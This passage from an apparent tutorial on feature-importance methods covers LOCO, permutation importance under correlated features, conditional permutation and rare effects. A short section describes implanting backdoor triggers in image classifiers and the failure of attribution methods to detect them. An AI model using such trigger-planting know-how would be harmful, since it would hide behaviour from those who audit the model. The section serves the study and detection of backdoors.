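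The fitted model can also distort importance. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a target with a coefficient of 5 on one feature and $-2$ on each of twenty others, all equally correlated. A version of LOCO that should have recovered the coefficient of 5 gave lower and lower values as the correlation increased. They found the same problem in three R packages for random forests and attributed it to overfitting. The signs of the coefficients may also have contributed, since Bladen and colleagues note that tree-based methods understate correlated features when the coefficients and correlations have opposite signs. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to its residuals, largely removed the bias.

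### Remedies that undo the correlation

The simplest correction divides a feature's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other features can't explain. In the first section's example, weight has a LOCO score of 0.45 and an unexplained variance of 45. The ratio is 0.01, which is the square of weight's coefficient, 0.10. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend this *normalised LOCO* for general use. It recovers the squared coefficient in a linear model, but some distortion remains in nonlinear models. For near-duplicates, it divides one tiny number by another, so small estimation errors can change the result greatly. For exact duplicates, it is undefined because both numbers are zero.

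*Decorrelated LOCO* goes further by asking what LOCO would have been if the feature had been independent of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, introduced it, and their later version divides by the feature's variance:

$$\text{DLOCO}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}\left(f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j}\right)\right]}{\text{Var}(X_j)},$$

where $\tilde{X}_j$ is a draw from the feature's own distribution. The measure is thus the total Sobol index's numerator, computed as if $X_j$ were independent and then put on the scale of a squared coefficient.

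This independence has two drawbacks. The formula requires predictions for combinations of values that the data may not contain, a problem that the next section covers. The bias of decorrelated LOCO is also proportional to the error in the fitted function, whereas LOCO's bias is proportional to the square of that error. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the target was $5X_1$ and a second feature was roughly three times the square of $X_1$. Few rows were far from that curve, and decorrelated LOCO was badly underestimated.

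This measure also doesn't correct the low scores of the ten sensors. It recovers a coefficient, and each coefficient in that network is only 0.1, so each copy would score 0.01. Verdinelli and Wasserman would say that the importance of an exact duplicate can't be identified from the data, because any division of the weight among the copies fits equally well. They prefer an infinitely long confidence interval to a score that wrongly suggests the feature is irrelevant.

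Verdinelli and Wasserman's 2021 paper also describes a cruder method, which drops every feature whose correlation with the one of interest exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, before computing LOCO. Each sensor would then get the full score of 1. But this method can also give irrelevant features a high score. In the model with target $5X_1$ and a correlation of 0.8, dropping $X_1$ would give the irrelevant $X_2$ a score of 16. The paper's main proposal is to assume that the feature has a simple effect, such as a straight line, on top of a flexible function of the others. This makes estimation easier, but the score may be wrong if the assumption is false.

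*Disentangled importance* doesn't try to isolate a feature's own coefficient. It divides the signal among the measurements that carry it:

1. Convert the correlated features into the same number of independent *latent variables*.
2. Compute the numerator of the total Sobol index for each latent variable.
3. Pass each latent variable's score back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each feature varies with it.

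At a correlation of 0.8 in the simple model above, the two relevant latent variables score 20 and 5. $X_1$ receives 80 percent of the first score and 20 percent of the second, which adds up to 17. $X_2$ receives the remaining 8.

Step 1 can convert the features in many ways, and the scores depend on which conversion is used. The default changes the features as little as possible, and with it the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ each approach 12.5 as the correlation in this model approaches 1. *Disentangled Feature Importance* also works through an example with two exact copies by hand, using a conversion that makes the shared signal one latent variable and pure noise the other. With that conversion, each copy would score the full 25. The paper accepts this dependence and describes its measure as a family of scores, so anyone who reports a score should also report the conversion. The conversion is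 difficult to estimate when there are many features and few rows.

### Scoring features in pairs and groups

Removing two features together can reveal a redundancy that removing them separately hides. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, propose the score

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \text{LOCO}_j + \text{LOCO}_k - \text{LOCO}_{\{j,k\}},$$

where the last term is the rise in loss when the model is retrained without either feature. For two copies of a signal with variance 1, this is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. For the product of two coin flips from earlier sections, it is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. A strongly negative score therefore indicates a redundant pair of important features, and a strongly positive one indicates an interaction. A pair that is both redundant and interacting can score close to zero, because the two effects have opposite signs.

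The pairwise score misses larger sets of duplicates. If there are three copies, removing any two leaves the third in place, so all three terms are zero. The paper also defines a score for larger sets, which would be nonzero for the ten sensors together, but it requires retraining without each of their 1,023 combinations. Even the pairwise score requires a lot of training, because 30 features make 435 pairs and each pair needs its own model. Little and colleagues reduce this work by training many small models on random subsets of the rows and features, then averaging the models that did not use a given pair. Once training is over, the scores take very little further computation, but they apply to this collection of small models, not to a network the analyst already has.

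The most direct remedy is to measure the importance of redundant features as a group. If we shuffle all ten sensor columns together, moving each row's readings as a block, the permutation importance is 2, however many copies there are. If we retrain without the whole group, the LOCO score is 1. SAGE can also treat each group as one player, which then gets the signal's full value.

An analyst who doesn't know the groups in advance can build one around a feature of interest. Verdinelli and Wasserman start with that feature alone, add the feature most correlated with the current group, recompute LOCO and repeat. They tested this on 1,000 rows with ten features, three of which had pairwise correlations of 0.95. The target was twice the product of the squares of two of these features, plus noise. LOCO rose as the correlated features were added to the group, which showed how much overlap had lowered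 the original score.

Grouping features is useful for images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can spread the evidence for a pen stroke over many of them. A 28 by 28 pixel image can be divided into 49 square patches of 16 pixels. If we assume, as a simplification, that the pixels within a patch always agree and that the network gives them equal weights, each pixel has $1/256$ of the patch's permutation importance, and the 16 individual scores add up to only $1/16$ of it. An importance map of single pixels could therefore look almost blank over a region the network depends on. Scoring patches instead of pixels also reduces the number of players for SAGE from 784 to 49.

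A patch's score can't show which pixels in the patch matter. Patch boundaries are also arbitrary, so two patches that share a stroke may still be partly redundant. Copying a patch from another image creates artificial edges. Larger groups have an advantage because an ideal LOCO score can't fall when a group gains a member, so a ranking of groups of different sizes partly reflects how the analyst drew the groups.

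Groups with a scientific meaning avoid some of this arbitrariness. *Disentangled Feature Importance* analyses whether 611 HIV samples resist an antibody, using 832 features in 14 biological groups. Only 30 individual features reached statistical significance, but at group level the antibody's binding site, the sites that vary with it, and the sites related to sugar molecules on the virus's surface stood out clearly. These groups are themselves correlated, and the disentangled score is designed to credit several of them for the same signal, so a predictor may not need them all.

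### Is the low score an error?

Verdinelli and Wasserman regard this loss of importance as misleading. They accept that LOCO is technically correct when it assigns zero importance to a duplicated feature, but they expect users to conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature at all. They think a measure should be zero only if the regression function doesn't involve the feature. It should also ignore the feature's correlation with the others and, in a linear model, equal the feature's squared coefficient. They concede that this last requirement is debatable.

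*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* defends low scores for features that share information, using house prices as an example. The number of rooms and the floor area overlap, while the neighbourhood adds information that neither contains, so someone interested in unique contributions should give less weight to rooms and floor area. The paper's *minimal axiom* requires that a feature score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Shapley values don't meet this requirement, but LOCO does for mean predictions with independent noise.

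*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves that its minimal axiom and the requirement about the regression function identify the same features as unimportant if the noise is additive and independent of the features, and no feature is an exact function of the others. Both criteria therefore require a positive score for a feature with a nonzero coefficient, even at a correlation of 0.99. LOCO's score of 2 percent and decorrelated LOCO's score of 100 percent both satisfy the axiom. The dispute is about how much to discount a score for overlap, whereas the axiom only specifies when a score should be zero. For exact duplicates, the paper recommends filtering out repeats or choosing one representative before computing any scores.

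A LOCO score of zero justifies dropping any one of the ten sensors, but not all ten, because each is dispensable only as long as another remains. An analyst who deletes all ten columns because each scores zero loses the entire signal. Deleting one column at a time and recomputing the scores avoids this mistake, because the last sensor's score rises to 1 once the other nine are gone.

Shapley-based scores seem to offer a compromise because they give every duplicate a positive share, and Verdinelli and Wasserman quote several researchers who recommend them for correlated features for this reason. The main objection, as in earlier sections, is that they also credit features the model never uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* demonstrates this with two normal features with a correlation of 0.6 and an output that depends on only one of them. Over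 100 repetitions with 10,000 rows each, SAGE consistently gave the irrelevant feature a positive score; the feature's exact share is 18 percent. A scientist looking for the variables behind an outcome would count this positive score as a false discovery.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* proposes a measure that behaves in the same way, and argues that such credit is intended because the score shows which measurements carry the predictive signal. A high value doesn't mean that the model needs the feature. This reasoning is reasonable for someone checking whether a column could act as a proxy for another, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the fitted network responds to.

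Bladen and colleagues distinguish *sensitivity*, which permutation importance measures, from *necessity*, which LOCO measures. If a feature has a high permutation score but a LOCO score near zero, the network uses it but could replace it. When the network has spread its weight across duplicate features, each scores low on both measures, so detecting them requires a group score.

### Self-repair in language models

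Compensation can also hide the importance of a network's internal parts. To measure what a hidden unit does, researchers *ablate* it by replacing its output with zero or an average value, then record how the prediction changes. In a language model, later layers may respond to the missing contribution by producing more of the same signal, which is called *self-repair*. Suppose a unit adds 3 to the logit of the correct next word, and without it a later unit adds 2 more than usual. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 1. Some of the compensation can come from normalisation steps, which divide a layer's signals by their overall size and so enlarge the rest when one disappears. Unlike with LOCO, the compensation involves no retraining and occurs within a single run of the same network. The drop of 1 correctly measures the total effect of removing the unit, but it underestimates what the unit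 contributes when it is present. Holding the later unit at its original output during the ablation would give the full drop of 3.

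## Can permuting correlated features overstate their importance instead?

Permutation importance can also be far too high for a correlated feature. Shuffling one of two correlated columns produces rows unlike any in the training data. The score then depends on how the model *extrapolates* to these rows, where it had no training outcomes to fit.

### Predictions where there are no data

Two of the previous section's temperature sensors, A and B, always agree, and the target here is the temperature itself. Both sensors read 5 degrees on a cold day and 25 on a warm one. Shuffling B's column can pair A's 5 with B's 25, which never happens in the training data. The table shows the previous section's two models, which divide the weight differently, and adds a third. All three predict every real row perfectly. The scores are multiples of the temperature's variance.

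| Model | Both read 5 | A reads 5, B reads 25 | Permutation importance of A | Permutation importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5A + 0.5B$ | 5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $A$ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| $4A - 3B$ | 5 | −55 | 32 | 18 |

B's score of 18 reflects the third model's formula, whose output changes sharply when the sensors disagree. But the sensors never disagree, so the score greatly overstates B's influence on predictions for rows that actually occur.

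Most correlated features sometimes diverge, but some combinations of their values are rare or impossible. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status means the model makes predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

### A simulation with ten features

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters with a target whose coefficients they knew:

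$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0\,X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except $X_1$ and $X_2$, which have a correlation of about 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained linear regressions, random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units on datasets of 2,000 rows. They computed permutation importance on the training rows and ranked the features from 1 (least important) to 10.

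Because all the features have the same spread, their coefficients determine the correct order of importance. If a model matched the formula exactly, each feature's score would be one sixth of its squared coefficient, whatever the correlation.

| Feature | Coefficient | Exact permutation importance | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $X_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
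| $X_1$ to $X_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 6 (five-way tie) |
| $X_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $X_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

When $X_1$ and $X_2$ were independent too, all three kinds of model reproduced this order. When the two were correlated, the forests and networks ranked them above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

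To see why the forests went wrong, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler target, $X_1$ plus noise, with 200 rows and an irrelevant second feature, $X_2$, correlated with $X_1$. A tree divides the space of feature values into rectangles and predicts the average training outcome in each. Almost no rows have high $X_1$ and low $X_2$, so a rectangle that covers this corner must extend either to rows where both features are low or to rows where both are high. Some trees do one and some do the other, so the forest's prediction in the corner depends on both features. Shuffling $X_2$ moves many rows into such corners, which gives the irrelevant feature a substantial score.

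This explains why an irrelevant feature can gain importance, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ were both relevant and also gained importance in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and Mentch attribute this partly to the two features' strong combined signal, which leads the trees to split on them more often. Bladen and colleagues similarly explain that a tree chooses one split at a time, and a split on $X_1$ also captures most of the effect of $X_2$. Considered alone, $X_1$ appears to raise the target by about 1.9 per unit, compared with 1.5 for $X_{10}$.

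The networks failed differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the simpler target, their predictions differed from one another much more in the empty corners than near the data. Squared error usually rises whether a prediction strays up or down, so this variation inflates the importance score.

### Why the linear model kept the right order

Hooker and Mentch prove that correlation can't mislead permutation importance for a linear model fitted by least squares. On the training rows, averaged over all shuffles, the score is

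$$\text{PI}_j = 2\hat{\beta}_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j),$$

where $\hat{\beta}_j$ is the fitted coefficient. The correlations with other features don't appear.

The proof splits the change in loss into two parts. The first is the mean squared change in the predictions. Shuffling changes each prediction by $\hat{\beta}_j$ times the change in the feature's value, so this part averages to the expression above. The second is a cross term between these changes and the model's errors. It averages to zero because least squares errors are uncorrelated with every column of the training data, and a shuffled column, averaged over all shuffles, is a constant. For weight in the first section's example, the formula gives $2 \times 0.01 \times 125 = 2.5$, the score we found there.

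*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) had already proved the more general rule from the section on Sobol indices, that a feature's score in an ideal additive model is twice the variance of its own term.

The theorem guarantees only that the score reflects the *fitted* coefficient, which may be far from the true one, and it doesn't cover regressions that contain products of features. The simulation also favored linear regression because the target was linear, so a plane that fitted the data along the diagonal was also right in the empty corners.

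### A rerun and a test on house prices

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times with different software. The forest again inflated the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The network's mean squared error on new rows was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear formula almost perfectly. A network that has learned the formula this well also extrapolates correctly. Correlated features and a flexible model are therefore not enough to produce the error that Hooker and Mentch found.

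The study also used the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 districts with 13 features. The target is the typical house value in thousands of dollars, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84. Of the three models, a linear regression with products of features had the best test performance ($R^2$ of about 0.92), yet shuffling worsened its predictions the most.

| Feature and model | Unrestricted permutation | Restricted permutation |
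|---|---|---|
| ZN (land zoned for large plots), regression with products | 220 | 0.72 |
| CRIM (crime rate), regression with products | 95 | 0.65 |
| RAD (access to highways), neural network | about four times the restricted score | – |

The restricted method, explained below, keeps the replaced rows close to the data. Without it, ZN was the regression's most important feature by a wide margin. ZN scored 220, while the most an accurate model with independent features could give is 169, twice the variance of the house values. With restricted permutation, RAD and TAX (the property tax rate) ranked highest.

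SHAP explanations of the same regression had similar problems. For one house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, the model predicted 6.0, but the tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. Some of the artificial rows used to compute this value had predictions as low as $-1000$. Marginal SAGE can use such rows too.

In the neural network, which had two layers of seven units, unrestricted permutation inflated the scores of both RAD and TAX relative to restricted permutation. The leading features kept the same order under both methods, with RAD and TAX first, followed by the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall impact of extrapolation on this network as low. The random forest's scores changed little. The study applied only restricted measures to its third dataset, 13 million names of US voters, so the two methods can't be compared there.

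Restricted permutation removes credit for information a feature shares with others as well as any extrapolation error, so a lower score under restriction doesn't prove that the original score contained such an error. In a linear model with normally distributed features, restriction would cut a score to a quarter at a correlation of 0.87, even if the model extrapolated perfectly. Redundancy alone could therefore account for a fourfold difference like RAD's. ZN's score fell by a factor of about 300, which would require a correlation of 0.998 with the other features combined. This and the prediction of $-1000$ make extrapolation a much better explanation for the regression than for the network.

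### Keeping the replaced rows realistic

The usual fix is conditional permutation, which shuffles only the part of a feature that the others don't predict. In the example of four people, the actual weights differ from those predicted from height by −3, 9, −9 and 3 kg. We shuffle these differences instead of the weights themselves. The person who is 150 cm tall, whose predicted weight is 53 kg, can then be assigned 62 kg, but no longer 80 kg.

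This simple version can still produce impossible values, such as a percentage above 100. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid them as follows:

1. Replace each value by its position in the feature's ranking, and convert this position into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
2. Predict the converted feature from the other converted features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions.
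4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values always stay within the observed range. If, after step 1, the features depend on each other the way jointly normal variables do, the new rows provably have the same distribution as the real ones. Otherwise the method is an approximation.

Another repair uses *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features generated without looking at the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, so a knockoff preserves the feature's correlations with the other features. We measure the rise in loss when the knockoff replaces the feature. Borgonovo and colleagues also generated knockoffs after the conversion in step 1. In the ten-feature simulation, both methods gave nearly correct conditional scores for the network and the linear model, with more scatter for the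 forest. But on the housing data, ZN still scored 54 with knockoffs, compared with 0.72 with shuffled prediction errors.

Every version needs a model of how the features depend on one another. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper written with Zhou, states in its subtitle that variable importance requires "at least one more model".

### Fewer false discoveries

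The best evidence for conditional permutation concerns irrelevant features that correlate with relevant ones. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, show why ordinary permutation can give such features a positive score even on unlimited test data. Suppose that the target is $X_1$ plus noise, that $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$, and that both have variance 1. Training on limited data might produce the model $0.9X_1 + 0.1X_2$. The $0.1X_2$ term makes up for most of the missing $0.1X_1$, so shuffling $X_2$ raises the mean squared error by $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.016$. With more test rows, the estimated score would converge to this value. The conditional score is zero, because the replacement values predict $X_1$ as well as the originals did.

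Judged by the model's output, 0.016 is not an error, since the model does use $X_2$. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that $X_2$ plays a role in the process behind the data. Chamma and colleagues measured how often this mistake happens with deep neural networks. Their simulated datasets had 300 rows and 100 features in ten correlated blocks, and the target depended on one feature from each of five blocks. As the correlation within blocks rose to 0.8, irrelevant features tested as significant under ordinary permutation more often than the intended 5 percent of the time. Conditional permutation kept to the intended rate throughout. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones, so conditional permutation mainly improved the statistical test.

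In a broader comparison with 1,000 rows and 50 features, LOCO and knockoffs controlled false discoveries but had little power, meaning they missed many of the relevant features. Conditional permutation with a deep network also controlled false discoveries and had good power.

The first of these designs favoured conditional scores because no two relevant features were correlated with each other, so it shows the benefit of ignoring shared information but not the drawback.

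### How a repair produces a very low score

The ten-feature simulation shows the drawback of conditional scores. At the higher correlation, Borgonovo and colleagues put the correct conditional score of $X_1$ and $X_2$ at 0.033, a fifth of the 0.167 that each scores when independent. The forest ranked both features too high under ordinary permutation, but a perfect conditional method would rank them above only the irrelevant $X_6$ and below $X_7$, whose coefficient is only half as large.

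Both papers warn against ordinary permutation, but they judge it by different standards. Hooker and Mentch compare scores with the coefficients, so for them the correct score of $X_1$ equals that of $X_3$. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional score as correct. By that standard, ordinary permutation would overstate the importance of $X_1$ fivefold even for a network that had learned the exact formula and made no bad predictions.

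Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional and refitting methods, but acknowledge that these lower the scores of correlated features relative to their coefficients. They tried conditional replacement, dropping the feature and retraining, retraining on shuffled values, and retraining on conditionally replaced values. Apart from random variation, the four methods ranked the features in the same order, and all of them lowered the importance of $X_1$ and $X_2$. So when these methods agree that a feature's score is low, that isn't evidence that its effect is small.

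With real data, it's often impossible to tell whether a repair such as retraining has removed an error or hidden a useful feature. In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by a forest's ordinary permutation score but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. They take this as a warning about the permutation score. But the dataset also records how warm the air *feels*, nearly the same information, so temperature could matter a lot and still score low after retraining.

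Chamma and colleagues found a similar case among 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large medical study. When they predicted age, conditional permutation rejected 16 of 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had found important. They interpret the 16 as spurious findings caused by correlation. However, they note that the truth is unknown and that two highly correlated features both get a conditional importance of zero, so some of the 16 may be signs of ageing that other brain measurements also capture.

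*Relative feature importance*, which Burk and colleagues include in their software, is a compromise. The analyst chooses which other features the replacement values must be consistent with. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation, and choosing all gives the conditional score. For a temperature sensor, she might choose the season and the hour but not the other sensors. A midnight reading in January is then replaced with one plausible for a winter night, and the sensor still gets credit for information it shares with its neighbours. However, the replacement may conflict with the other sensors' readings in ways that never occurred in the model's training data.

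Another way to stay near the data is to move each feature only a short distance. *Accumulated local effects*, or ALE, divide a feature's range into small intervals and record how the prediction changes between the ends of the interval containing the row's value. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from these changes. The first averages their squares, so it shrinks as the intervals narrow. In a linear model with a coefficient of 1 and ten equal intervals between 0 and 1, it is 0.005, compared with 0.083 for the quantity it is meant to resemble. The second divides each change by the interval's width before squaring it, which gives a squared slope. In the ten-feature simulation, this score was the same for $X_1$ and $X_2$ as for $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, as their coefficients would suggest. It avoided both the inflation and the deflation, though Borgonovo and colleagues caution that ALE-based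 scores are sensitive to the choice of intervals.

### What decides the direction of the error

Gregorutti and colleagues noted in 2013 that researchers had reached no consensus on how correlation affects importance scores. One reason is that studies hold different things constant. Hooker and Mentch fixed the coefficients and varied the correlation between the features. Gregorutti and colleagues instead fixed each feature's correlation with the outcome, $\tau$. For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of $c$ with each other, the ideal linear model gives each a coefficient of $\tau/(1+c)$, so

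$$\text{PI}_j = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2.$$

The table uses $\tau = 0.2$ and an outcome with variance 1.

| Correlation between the features | Coefficient of each | Permutation importance of each |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.022 |

When two features are positively correlated, they carry much the same information, so the model spreads its weight over both and both scores fall, as they did for the ten sensors. But if the correlation is strongly negative, the two terms mostly cancel, so the model needs large coefficients. Its output has a variance of only 0.8, but shuffling one feature removes the cancellation and raises the loss by 8. The model is already ideal, so a better fit wouldn't prevent this.

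A random forest may instead understate the importance of both features on the same data. With coefficients of 2 and a correlation of −0.9, each feature considered alone appears to raise the outcome by only 0.2 per unit, because the other feature tends to fall as it rises. Splitting on either one alone therefore does little to improve a tree's predictions, which explains the understatement that Bladen and colleagues describe. When the signs of the coefficients and the correlation agree, forests overstate the features' importance.

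The overstatement also depends on the number of training rows. Hooker and Mentch repeated their simulation with coefficients of 0.8 on $X_1$ and $X_2$, which should have given them an average rank of 4. With few rows, any correlation lifted them above the more influential $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$. Adding rows removed this error when the correlation was weak. With strong correlation, their average rank fell as rows were added but never below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

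Small samples can also inflate permutation importance in a linear regression. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.99, one of them is irrelevant, and both features and the noise have variance 1. With 100 training rows, the irrelevant feature's fitted coefficient typically differs from zero by about 0.7, and the other coefficient shifts in the opposite direction. The irrelevant feature then has an expected permutation importance of about 1, as large as the noise variance. With 10,000 rows, its expected importance is about 0.01.

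The size of the error depends on how a model behaves away from its data. Products of features can grow without limit, as the housing regression showed, while a forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend plotting the predictions for real and shuffled rows together. House values of minus a million dollars would stand out in such a plot, but a forest's errors could easily go unnoticed because its predictions look plausible even where there is no data.

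## Can averaging hide a feature that matters only in some cases?

A global importance score is an average over rows, so a feature with a strong effect in a few rows can score lower than one with a modest effect in all of them. For example, a hospital model's predictions might depend on the blood level of a drug only for the one patient in a hundred who takes it. The level may determine that patient's prediction, but the other 99 rows lower its global score because it has no effect in them. This can happen without correlation or bad extrapolation, the causes discussed in the last two sections.

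### A switch that is on in one row in a hundred

Suppose that the model computes

$$f(X) = X_1 + 5\,G\,X_3,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, $G$ is a switch that equals 1 in 1 percent of rows and 0 in the rest, and all three are independent. $X_1$ contributes 1 to the output variance. The other term has a variance of 25 while the switch is on and 0 while it is off, so it contributes 0.25 on average. The table gives the exact scores, with permutation importance calculated for a model that matches the true regression function.

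| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| $X_3$ | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| $G$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For patients who take the drug, the switch is on and the drug level, $X_3$, accounts for 25 of the output's variance of 26, or 96 percent. Yet every score in the table puts $X_3$ far below $X_1$. The first-order index understates $X_3$ the most because the switch is usually off, so knowing $X_3$ shifts the average output by only $0.05X_3$.

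The total index of 0.20 correctly measures how much $X_3$ affects the output across the whole population. It is an underestimate only as a measure of the feature's influence in the rows where the switch is on.

An effect of size $b$ in a fraction $p$ of rows adds $pb^2$ to the variance. Squaring therefore gives rare, large effects some protection. If we scored features by the average absolute change in output instead, $X_3$ would get a twentieth of the score of $X_1$ rather than a quarter. But the protection runs out as the switch becomes rarer:

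| Rows with the switch on | Total index of $X_3$ | Permutation importance of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

$X_3$ supplies 96 percent of the variance whenever the switch is on, in every row of this table except the last.

### A trigger that the test data don't contain

In the last row of the table, $G$ is a column of zeros. Shuffling it leaves it unchanged, so $G$ scores exactly zero, whatever the model would predict for $G = 1$. $X_3$ scores zero too. SAGE and Sobol indices give the same result if they take their replacement values from these data, and collecting more rows with $G = 0$ doesn't change it. Retraining without $G$ doesn't reveal its influence either, because the old and new models predict such rows about equally well.

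Someone can deliberately make a feature matter only in some cases by tampering with a network's training so that a particular pattern in the input, the *trigger*, produces an output chosen in advance. Without the trigger, such a *backdoored* network behaves normally. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted twelve backdoors in an image classifier. One of them made the network classify pictures as "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time when a smiley face was pasted into them, yet all twelve together lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by only 2.9 percentage points. They point out that a method that relies on a dataset can't discover a trigger unless the dataset already contains it.

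Attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction, may miss a trigger even when it is in the data. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these methods on images with a pasted trigger. Most did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. *What Do You See?* (2020) found that only one of seven methods could identify whole triggers with high confidence. *TrojanZoo* (2020) reported a more encouraging result, but its test requires already having the trigger, because it compared attribution maps for 100 images with and without it. For the attacker's target class, the maps differed by 8.52 percent in a backdoored network and by 0.12 percent in a clean one.

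Accidental triggers may be more common than malicious ones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to the images of the youngest patients. The networks learned to rely on the tag. The researchers advise that a user needs images containing the suspected signal to confirm such reliance, but this advice is of little use to a user who has no particular signal in mind.

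In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had received no warning, the median rating of a defective model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made people more hesitant, but didn't lead them to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious signals.

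These experiments all concern images and explanations of single predictions, so they don't test permutation importance or SAGE directly. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports that feature rankings stayed mostly the same after tampering, but the rankings came from scores built into other classifiers, not from permutation. The zero for a constant column needs no experiment, since it follows from the definition.

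### When one feature is enough

A feature can also have little effect because the output is already at its maximum. Suppose a model predicts whether a hospital ward has electricity, and the ward has two independent supply lines, each working 90 percent of the time. The output is 1 if at least one line works and 0 if both are down.

Shuffling the first line's column can change the output only in the 10 percent of rows where the second line is down. In those rows, the shuffle changes the first line's value 18 percent of the time, since it usually replaces "working" with "working". So the output changes in 1.8 percent of all rows, and the permutation importance under squared error is 0.018.

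| Change to the inputs | Rows in which the output changes |
|---|---|
| Shuffle one line | 1.8% |
| Shuffle both lines together | 2.0% |
| Switch one line off everywhere | 9% |
| Switch both lines off everywhere | 99% |

The previous remedy for features that can replace each other, shuffling them as a group, fails here because the lines are independent and nearly always on. A shuffled pair therefore almost always contains a working line. Only switching both off shows that the ward's power depends entirely on them.

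The total Sobol index, by contrast, is high for each line (0.91), because it is measured relative to the output's variance, which is only 0.0099. Both numbers are right, because a change in one line seldom changes the prediction, but both lines are usually involved when the prediction does change.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes this problem for explanations of single predictions. Researchers at the time often covered part of an image, or changed one letter of a DNA sequence, and watched the output. Shrikumar and colleagues warned that such methods may underestimate features whose contribution has *saturated*, meaning that more of the feature no longer raises the output. In their example, a small network adds two inputs, and its output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting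 either to 0 changes nothing. The slope of the output is also zero there, so methods that use this slope assign no importance to either input. Probabilities close to 1 saturate in the same way.

DeepLIFT compares the input with a *reference input* that the analyst chooses, such as a blank image, and divides the difference in output among the features. In the example, if the reference sets both inputs to 0, the output is 1 higher than at the reference, and each input gets 0.5.

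Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical. In the power supply example, consider a row in which both lines work. If the reference is "both lines off", each line's Shapley share of the prediction is 0.5. If we instead average over references drawn from the data, the starting prediction is already 0.99, so each line's share is only 0.005. The "both lines off" reference suits an engineer who wants to know what keeps the lights on, while averaging suits someone who wants to know why this ward differs from a typical one.

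### Averages that favour steep slopes

Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, propose a way to find features with strong but localised effects. They start from the partial derivative of the output with respect to a feature. This is the slope at each row, or the change in output per unit of the feature when the feature moves by a tiny amount. Software for training neural networks can compute the slopes for all the features with about as much computation as running the network on the data.

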